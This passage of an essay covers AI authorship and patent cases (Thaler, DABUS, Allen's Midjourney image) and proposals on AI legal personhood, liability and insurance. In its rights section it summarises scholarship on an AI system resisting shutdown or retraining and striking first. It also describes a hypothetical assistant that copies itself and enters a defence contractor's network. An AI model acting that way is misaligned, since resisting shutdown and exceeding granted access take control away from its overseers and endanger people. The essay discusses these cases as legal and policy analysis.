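- They have a nationality and a home, which the act mentions when it protects unpublished works.
- They have intentions, because a joint work requires authors who intend to merge their contributions.

Where the act mentions machines, it treats them as things that people own, repair and use.

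Millett acknowledged that none of these provisions would be enough alone, and relied on them together. Plenty of authors have no children, and married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books when they could not own the copyright. A company has no widow or lifespan either, but Congress gave works made for hire a fixed term, the shorter of 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, and wrote no similar rule for machines.

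Millett also considered how people understood authorship when Congress passed the act in 1976. The Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973. In 1978, a commission set up by Congress concluded that a computer, like a camera or typewriter, is "an inert instrument" that does only what someone directs it to do. This poorly describes a program that produces a picture nobody specified, but Millett's argument still holds because she used the description as evidence of what Congress meant by "author".

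### The machine as an employee

The work-for-hire argument failed because of the word "considered". The act says that an employer is "considered the author", and Millett read this to mean that the rights in a human's work pass instantly to the employer, so if no human created the work, there are no rights to pass on.

Thaler objected that companies can register works without identifying any human contributor. This shows only that the Copyright Office doesn't ask companies to identify one. For most of copyright's history nobody had a reason to ask, because a company could get a novel written only by paying a person.

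Employers' liability for their workers' mistakes extends to software more easily than the work-for-hire rule does, because the usual grounds for liability (control, profit and ability to pay) don't depend on the worker being a person. The work-for-hire rule gathers the rights of perhaps hundreds of employees in one company, so that the company can sell a film without asking each of them. The Creativity Machine has no rights to gather. The rule also rewards employers for paying people to create, and this reason has some force in Thaler's case because he put effort into building his machine.

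Millett answered that machines don't respond to economic incentives, while people who use AI can still own what they make with its help. The rule requires only a human author, and she suggested that this could be the person who created, operated or used the AI. Thaler argued that he was that person. The court refused to consider this claim, because he had told the Copyright Office that the picture lacked traditional human authorship and had not properly challenged the trial judge's finding that he had given up the argument. So the court never decided when someone who runs an AI program is the author of its output, a question that matters to far more people than Thaler's.

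On 2 March 2026 the US Supreme Court refused, without comment, to hear the case. The government's lawyers had urged it to refuse, while groups on both sides of the debate wanted a ruling, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) explains that the appeals court's decision stands, though the justices have not addressed it.

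### The farmer and the lamb

Thaler had meanwhile filed patent applications around the world for a food or drink container and an emergency light beacon. He said that another of his machines, DABUS, had invented both. In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin wrote for all five judges that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person. Every judge who had considered that question earlier in the case had reached the same conclusion.

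Thaler also argued that he owned whatever DABUS devised because he owned DABUS. He relied on accession, the doctrine that gives the owner of a ewe any lamb she bears, as Lewis Silkin's *UK Supreme Court holds an AI machine cannot be an inventor* (2023) explains. Kitchin rejected this because the doctrine covers physical things that come from other physical things. IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) quotes him as seeing "no principled basis" for extending it to ideas. His second reason was that the act lists who may be granted a patent and allows grants "to no other person". An employer is on the list, but only because it claims through an employee who invented something. Thaler met the same obstacle in Washington.

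The reason for the farmer's rule helps explain why Kitchin was right. Only one farmer can keep a lamb, so the law has to pick someone, and the ewe's owner has fed and housed the mother. Any number of factories can use a container design at once, so people can benefit from it without anyone owning it. A patent deliberately restricts that use in return for a published description of the invention. Under the same rule, the owner of a program could also run thousands of copies and own everything they devised, whereas a ewe has one or two lambs a year.

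Kitchin said the case did not decide whether the law should allow patents on machine-made inventions, which he considered a matter of policy. He also noted that Thaler had never claimed to be the inventor who used DABUS as "a highly sophisticated tool", and that the outcome might well have been different if he had. Nobody investigated whether DABUS had really worked alone; the patent office had to accept what Thaler told it.

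### Allen's 624 prompts

Most people who use AI describe it as a tool, as Kitchin suggested. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that AI may assist a human author without affecting copyright. It concludes that copyright doesn't cover material that a human had too little control over, and that prompts alone don't give enough control with current, generally available technology. The Office thought existing law could handle these questions case by case.

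Jason Allen is testing that conclusion in a federal court in Colorado. His picture "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" won a digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He made it in four steps:

1. He entered prompts into Midjourney, an image generator, at least 624 times. Each time it returned four pictures.
2. He chose one and had Midjourney generate variations on it.
3. He picked the variation he liked best and retouched it in Photoshop.
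4. He enlarged the result with other software.

Allen refused to show the Office his prompts, saying it could be like explaining a magic trick. The Office offered to register his own changes if he gave up any claim to the image Midjourney had generated, but he declined and sued.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares Allen to an art collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one, but is not the painter. It adds that the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve quite different pitchers, so Midjourney must have determined most of what each one looked like. Allen replies that luck has always played a part in art, for example in photography. The Office had already considered the painter Jackson Pollock, who dripped paint onto canvas. According to the National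 Law Review, it answered that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and where each addition went.

The owl pitchers are good evidence that a short prompt leaves most of a picture open, but weaker evidence about someone who tries 624 times and keeps the best of roughly 2,500 pictures. A wildlife photographer may also take thousands of shots of a fox whose movements she can't control, and she owns the copyright in the one she prints. But she picks the position, lens and moment for each shot, while Allen, on the Office's account, could only accept or reject whole images. He might have strengthened his case by disclosing the prompts. The government's lawyers also say that the case doesn't concern newer models, which let people edit an image step by step in plain English. Someone who spends a day using one to change one detail at a time would be working much more like a painter.

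Thaler called his machine an author, but the courts treated it as a tool. In Allen's case, the Copyright Office compares Midjourney to a commissioned artist, although Allen calls it a tool. These positions are consistent because the Office treats a program as a tool only to the extent that a person controls what it expresses. So the label "tool" is only a conclusion about who had control. The comparison with a commissioned artist is also incomplete, because a human artist would own the copyright and could sell it to the collector, whereas Midjourney has no copyright to sell.

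Allen's case was still undecided in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

### Laboratory equipment that has ideas

The US Patent Office also describes AI as a tool. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) likens AI systems to laboratory equipment, computer software and research databases. Under US law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in their mind. A general goal or research plan isn't enough. The Office accepts that AI systems may "generate ideas", but says they remain tools of the human who conceived the invention.

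This works well if there is such a human. A chemist who has a molecule in mind and uses software to predict its shape is plainly the inventor. It is harder to apply to cases like the proteins described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026). General-purpose models designed these proteins, specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, and laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. OpenAI says 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News (*OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, November 2026).

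Suppose a biologist asks a model for proteins that bind to a particular virus and receives 20 designs. If each has an independent 11 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 90 percent

The biologist tests all 20 designs and finds one that binds. Choosing the virus only set a goal, and testing the designs doesn't seem to make her the inventor either. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), which supplies much of the Patent Office's standard, government scientists had tested whether the drug AZT worked against HIV. The court held that they were not joint inventors on most of the patents, because the company's scientists already had the idea. A human colleague who had written the list of designs would be the inventor, but because a model wrote it, there seems to be no inventor.

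Anyone who reads a published patent forms the idea it describes without becoming an inventor, which weakens the argument that she conceived the protein when she read and understood the model's answer. The Patent Office says that the inventor of a new plant variety, including one developed with AI, must have contributed to creating the plant as well as recognising that it is unique.

The model's developers also have a weak claim. Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) notes that under earlier guidance, now withdrawn, someone who built or trained a system to solve a specific problem could be an inventor, but merely owning or overseeing one was not enough. The engineers who trained a general-purpose model did not have a particular protein in mind.

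Machine authorship raises less difficulty in mathematics. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). Nobody can patent a theorem, and copyright protects the wording of a proof but not its reasoning. If no human wrote the proof, anyone may copy its text, but mathematicians lose nothing they used to own.

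### Is the gap a mistake?

Thaler thinks the gap is a fault, because denying protection discourages people from building and running creative machines. AEI's *Another Courtroom Loss for AI Creations as Automatoners Prevail Again* points out that the trial judge who ruled against him also assumed that only humans truly create and that machines slavishly follow their programmers. That assumption is hard to maintain about a program that designs a working protein. But Millett's ruling didn't depend on it, so better evidence that machines are creative would not have changed the result. She mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and left it to Congress and the Copyright Office to deal with such machines if they arrive.

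Others think the law is working as intended. The Copyright Office reports that the vast majority of commenters on the issue agreed that copyright should not cover wholly machine-made material, and some worried that a flood of it would weaken people's incentive to create. Denying copyright seems right for machine-made pictures. A program can make another one for a few cents, so nobody needs decades of exclusive rights as encouragement.

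The rule is also easy to evade. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* welcomes the decision but expects it to have little practical effect, since applicants can name the person who used the AI as the author. Allen's original application named him as sole author and did not mention Midjourney. The Office, which handles about half a million applications a year, found out because the picture was in the news. The Patent Office also presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. Thaler got no patent after saying that his machines had worked alone, but someone who doesn't disclose a machine's role may get one that lasts until a competitor challenges it in court.

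The argument for protection is stronger for medicines, because a model can make designing a protein cheap but doesn't remove the cost of testing it on patients. A company that pays for trials needs some way to recover the money, whoever had the idea. Patents are one way, but US law also gives a new biological medicine 12 years during which regulators may not approve a copy that relies on the original company's data, and this protection doesn't require an inventor. A rival could still pay for its own trials. Extending that kind of protection seems better than letting a machine's owner patent whatever the machine devises, because it rewards the company that tested the medicine rather than the one that could generate the most designs.

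## Legal personhood for AI: bans in US states and the proposals they oppose

Stephen Thaler's Creativity Machine could not be an author partly because authors must be able to own property, which only a legal person can do. A legal person is an entity that can hold rights, own property, sue and be sued. Legislators can decide which entities qualify, and since 2022 several US states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Some scholars want to grant it to AI for limited purposes, and Delaware has drafted a law that would let an AI program run a company.

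### Why companies are persons

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) explains that most legal systems recognise both natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, such as companies. According to *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), the idea of a fictional person is traditionally credited to a commentary that Pope Innocent IV wrote in 1250. He used the idea to explain how a monastery could have rights, but he thought those rights differed in kind from a human being's because a monastery has no soul.

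The legal fiction that an organization is a person is useful because the organization can outlast its members and others can deal with it as a single party. If a monastery's land belonged to the monks individually, each monk's death would raise the question of who inherited his share. A supplier owed money by a firm with 5,000 shareholders would much rather sue one company than 5,000 people. Neither purpose requires the organization to think or feel.

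But a company acts through people, who remain answerable for what they do. A director who signs a fraudulent contract can go to prison, and a van driver is liable for a crash even if the employer pays. Legislatures have also given personhood to things that are not groups of people. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, but arranged for two people to act on its behalf.

### The bans

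Idaho's 2022 statute, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, bars personhood for "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects", but preserves the status of companies, cities and other bodies that the state already recognised. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that stops government bodies from recognising AI, lakes, plants, the weather and many other things as persons. These lists suggest that legislators were at least as worried about rivers and animals as about AI.

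North Dakota has a similar ban, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Cody Maynard, who sponsored an Oklahoma bill, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". This comparison is a good reason not to let AI vote, but a company has no feelings either, and it can own property. Whether AI should have some of a company's powers depends on what those powers would be for.

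Ohio's bill goes much further than Idaho's law. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to keep humans firmly in control of machines, Fox News reports. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*:

- AI systems are "nonsentient entities" and cannot be persons.
- They cannot marry, own property, or serve as a director, officer or manager of a company.
- The owner or user is responsible for harm that an AI system causes, and developers can be liable for defects.
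- Any attempt to hold an AI system itself liable is void.

Legislators can't determine by vote whether a machine is conscious, and they don't need to, since companies are legal persons without being conscious. The rule on who can manage a company matters more. Idaho's law denies AI systems personhood but does not address a company that leaves every decision to one. Ohio's bill would prevent this by barring AI systems from managing companies.

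The Ohio House of Representatives' page for the bill, *House Bill 469*, lists three committee hearings in October and November 2025. TechNet, an industry group, testified against the bill. In November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for passing any AI rules. The bill was still in committee in April 2026.

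Other states took up the idea in 2026. Tennessee lawmakers voted 93 to 2 that AI is not a person, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). In September a Kentucky representative proposed that AI should be neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026). *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (Terjesen and Ryall, 2026) lists similar bills in Pennsylvania, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states that now explicitly prohibit AI personhood.

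### Electronic persons and bundles of duties

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The Parliament worried that a robot that learns could injure someone in a way its maker had not foreseen, leaving the victim with nobody to sue. It also suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a compensation fund.

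More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter in 2018. They thought the Parliament overestimated robots and wrongly supposed that victims could not prove who was liable. They added that a robot with the legal status of a natural person would have human rights, and that a company's legal status requires people to direct and represent it. The Commission did not adopt the idea. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports that later official documents mostly warn about the dangers of treating AI as human.

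The letter's remark about robots' abilities is now out of date, but its point about companies still holds. In *Of, for, and by the People*, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant (2017) warn that if no human being stands behind the legal person, a manufacturer could use a robot's personhood to shield itself from liability, leaving victims to sue a defendant that has no money and that no court can effectively punish. Air Canada would have gained a similar advantage if its chatbot had been a separate entity. California's AB 316 now bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

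Legal personhood has shielded an organization's members from its debts in a case that had nothing to do with AI. The International Tin Council, through which governments supported the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 Britain's highest court held that the creditors could not recover the debts from the member governments, because the council was a separate legal person.

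Joel Leibo and colleagues are more optimistic in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate. For example, a legislature could let an AI agent sign contracts and make it pay compensation from a dedicated fund, without giving it a vote or a right not to be switched off. The legislature would not have to decide whether the agent was conscious.

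Maritime law already does something similar. If a shipowner abroad won't pay for repairs, a court can arrest the ship and sell it. This works because the ship is valuable and the owner can't use it while the court holds it. If a court seized a copy of a model's weights, the owner could keep running other copies. The court would need to seize something that can't be copied, such as money.

### Could rights for AI make people safer?

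Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2024), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are concerned with future AI systems that are powerful and have goals people don't share. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People would want to switch off or retrain such a system, and the system would want to prevent this.
2. The law treats AI as property, so the system can't keep anything that it gains by cooperating.
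3. Each side therefore has a reason to strike before the other does.
4. If the system could own property, make contracts and sue over breaches, both sides could profit from trade, and they would lose those profits if they fought.

Suppose trade is worth 10 a year to the AI system, striking first would bring it a one-time gain of 50, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that trade ends for an unrelated reason. Trade will last ten years on average, so it is worth 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 and peace is the better choice. If the system can't keep what it earns, trade is worth nothing to it and striking is better. People face a similar choice about whether to shut the system down.

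If an AI would gain 500 by attacking, however, rights worth 100 won't prevent the attack. An AI that can own property may also use it to become stronger, which would increase its gain from attacking. Hoel and Aguirre fear something like this, and argue that almost any rights for AI would lead towards a "rights monster" that disempowers people. Salib and Goldstein's argument is strongest when neither side expects to win easily. It doesn't give much reason to grant rights to today's chatbots, which people can switch off without a fight.

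### Delaware's AI companies

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, is considering a more limited experiment. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company" managed by an AI agent and owned by a single person or ordinary company. The artificial intelligence company could hold property and make contracts, but the AI agent would own nothing. The owner could replace or retrain the agent, and only the owner could start a lawsuit in the company's name.

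A committee would decide which companies could join a 30-month trial. Under the draft, a court would presume that the agent knew any fact it could derive from its training and intended any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. This is close to the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin recommend.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that people will run businesses with AI agents whatever the law is, so it is better to give victims a defendant they can identify. They are promoting their own plan, since Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and John Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the AIC. Jenkins (2026) asks why anyone would want an entity that protects "the owners of Skynet from liability", referring to the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

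On 26 October James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the state's plan to let AI agents run companies (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). The draft would also exempt many of the records that companies submit from the state's freedom of information law. Legislators had not yet introduced the draft in mid-November (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026).

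### Which copy is the person?

A court that punishes a person needs to know who committed the offence, and it can usually identify a human offender by their body. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out smaller agents, and one of these programs connects to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the programs no longer exist.

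| Who counts as the person | What a penalty for fraud would affect | What copying and deletion would do |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | Very little, since the instance may stop running when its task ends | Each copy starts with a clean record, and deletion ends the case |
| The weights | Every user of the model, including a hospital that had nothing to do with the fraud | Copies are all the same person, which survives as long as anybody keeps the file |
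| A registered company that uses AI | The company's money, whichever instance acted | Nothing, since the company can change models and still owe the debt |

Arbel and colleagues use imaginary twins, Anna and Betty, to show why the choice matters. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her money before a court can take it. To deter them, a court would have to treat them as two people in the first situation and as one in the second. A similar problem arose in Brazil, where a court ordered identical twins to both pay child support because a DNA test couldn't show which was the father.

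Instances of an AI model could resemble separate individuals or parts of one. Two instances working for rival firms may have opposed goals, while a thousand working on one task may have no preference about which of them finishes it. To avoid having to decide which they are, Arbel and colleagues propose giving legal personhood to a registered company run by AI and owned by people. No contract or payment would bind the company without its digital certificate.

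It is also unclear how a penalty would deter an AI. People fear a fine because they want the money for something else, and fear prison because they would lose years of their lives. A model would lose no years of life if its weights were stored on a server for a decade, and storing them would cause no one hardship. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI agents pursue goals and need money and computing power to reach them, so an agent could take a fine into account as it does any other obstacle. They have built a simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties.

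That reply is reasonable for an agent that manages a budget over several months, but much weaker for an instance that answers one customer and then stops. That instance won't be running when the court rules, and the fine doesn't change the weights that later instances use. It makes more sense to fine a company, such as the developer, that can retrain the model or stop using it.

### An entity with too little to lose

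Even an AI system that responds perfectly to fines will take too few precautions if it owns too little. Suppose an AI entity has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm in a year, and a $20,000 precaution would reduce that chance to 5 percent. The precaution would prevent $50,000 of harm on average, so it is well worth taking.

But an entity that owns $10,000 can't lose more than that. The precaution would cut its expected loss from $1,000 to $500, so it would be spending $20,000 to save $500. It won't take the precaution, even if it could borrow the money. A company with $5 million would have to pay for the whole harm, so the precaution would save it $50,000, and it would take the precaution even if it didn't care about the victims.

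| Assets the entity can lose | Average saving from the precaution | Worth $20,000 to the entity? |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $500 | No |
| $100,000 | $5,000 | No |
| $400,000 | $20,000 | Break-even |
| $1 million or more | $50,000 | Yes |

In general, the entity needs assets of at least

cost of the precaution ÷ reduction in the chance of harm

which here is 20,000 ÷ 0.05 = $400,000. (The figure is about $380,000 if the entity pays for the precaution from the same assets, because a court can't take money that it has already spent.)

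People can also have too little money to pay for the harm they cause, but they have other reasons to be careful, while an AI entity has only its assets to lose.

### Insurance, capital and owners

Compulsory insurance could solve the problem if insurers can check for the precaution. A policy covering the full $1 million would cost about $100,000 a year without the precaution and $50,000 with it, ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit. The entity would save $50,000 in premiums by spending $20,000 on the precaution. If the insurer can't tell whether the entity has taken the precaution, it will charge the same premium either way and the entity will again not take it. An insurer could check by testing the model.

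An insurer, like an airline that replaces 200 advisers with one chatbot, is exposed to faults that copies of a model share. If it covers 1,000 entities that run the same model, it may pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. Insurers would probably limit how many users of one model they covered, or charge more. An entity's owner would at least learn from a high premium that the business was dangerous.

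Minimum capital is simpler, and Delaware's draft relies on it. The Secretary of State would set an amount, and each AI company's assets would have to exceed its debts by at least that much. In the example, $400,000 would be just enough to give the company a reason to take the precaution, but if the harm happened anyway, the victims would still be $600,000 short. A $40,000 precaution that reduced the risk by the same amount would still be worth taking, but the company would have no reason to take it unless it held $800,000. Because the right minimum varies with the precaution, an official setting one figure for all businesses would often get it wrong.

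The draft is least clear about owner liability. The owner is generally not liable for the AI company's acts if the AI company had adequate capital at the time, unless the owner used it for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or knowingly let it act outside its stated purpose. Spotlight Delaware reports that this liability shield is the incentive for a company to join the trial.

The draft requires the owner to add whatever money is needed to keep the AI company adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce this duty. This might weaken the shield. If the minimum were $100,000 and a company with $150,000 and no debts caused $1 million of harm, the shield would seem to protect the owner. But once the victims won their case, the company would owe far more than it had, and the owner might have to cover the shortfall. Jenkins notes that the law professor Ann Lipton has also questioned whether the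 entity would provide the intended protection. The legislature should decide whether owners must cover such shortfalls before anyone relies on the shield.

If the owner has to pay, the victims are no worse off than if the owner had run the business directly. If the owner is shielded from liability, the victims have less protection than they would against an ordinary company with the same assets, because that company's managers can also be personally liable.

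Even where a state bans AI personhood, anybody can form an ordinary company with $10,000 and have it operate an AI system, leaving little money to compensate victims. Ohio's bill would let a victim reach a parent company by showing that it deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages, used the corporate structure to hide liability, or directly controlled risky decisions while hiding behind layers of companies. Intent is hard to prove, though, and a parent might have underestimated the risk. Requiring insurance for dangerous uses of AI would protect victims without proof of motive, whether or not the state banned AI personhood.

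Arbel and colleagues think that owners' liability isn't enough by itself, because owners often can't predict or monitor what their agents do. They compare relying on it alone to a legal system in which, if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, Wal-Mart would be liable but the employee would not. The comparison works well for monitoring but less well for punishment, since an employee has a life outside Wal-Mart, while an AI agent's only money comes from its owner or its business. Making the agent's company pay from its own funds may still help when the owner is abroad or impossible to find. It would not help much if the owner had died, because Delaware's draft requires a company without an owner to close.
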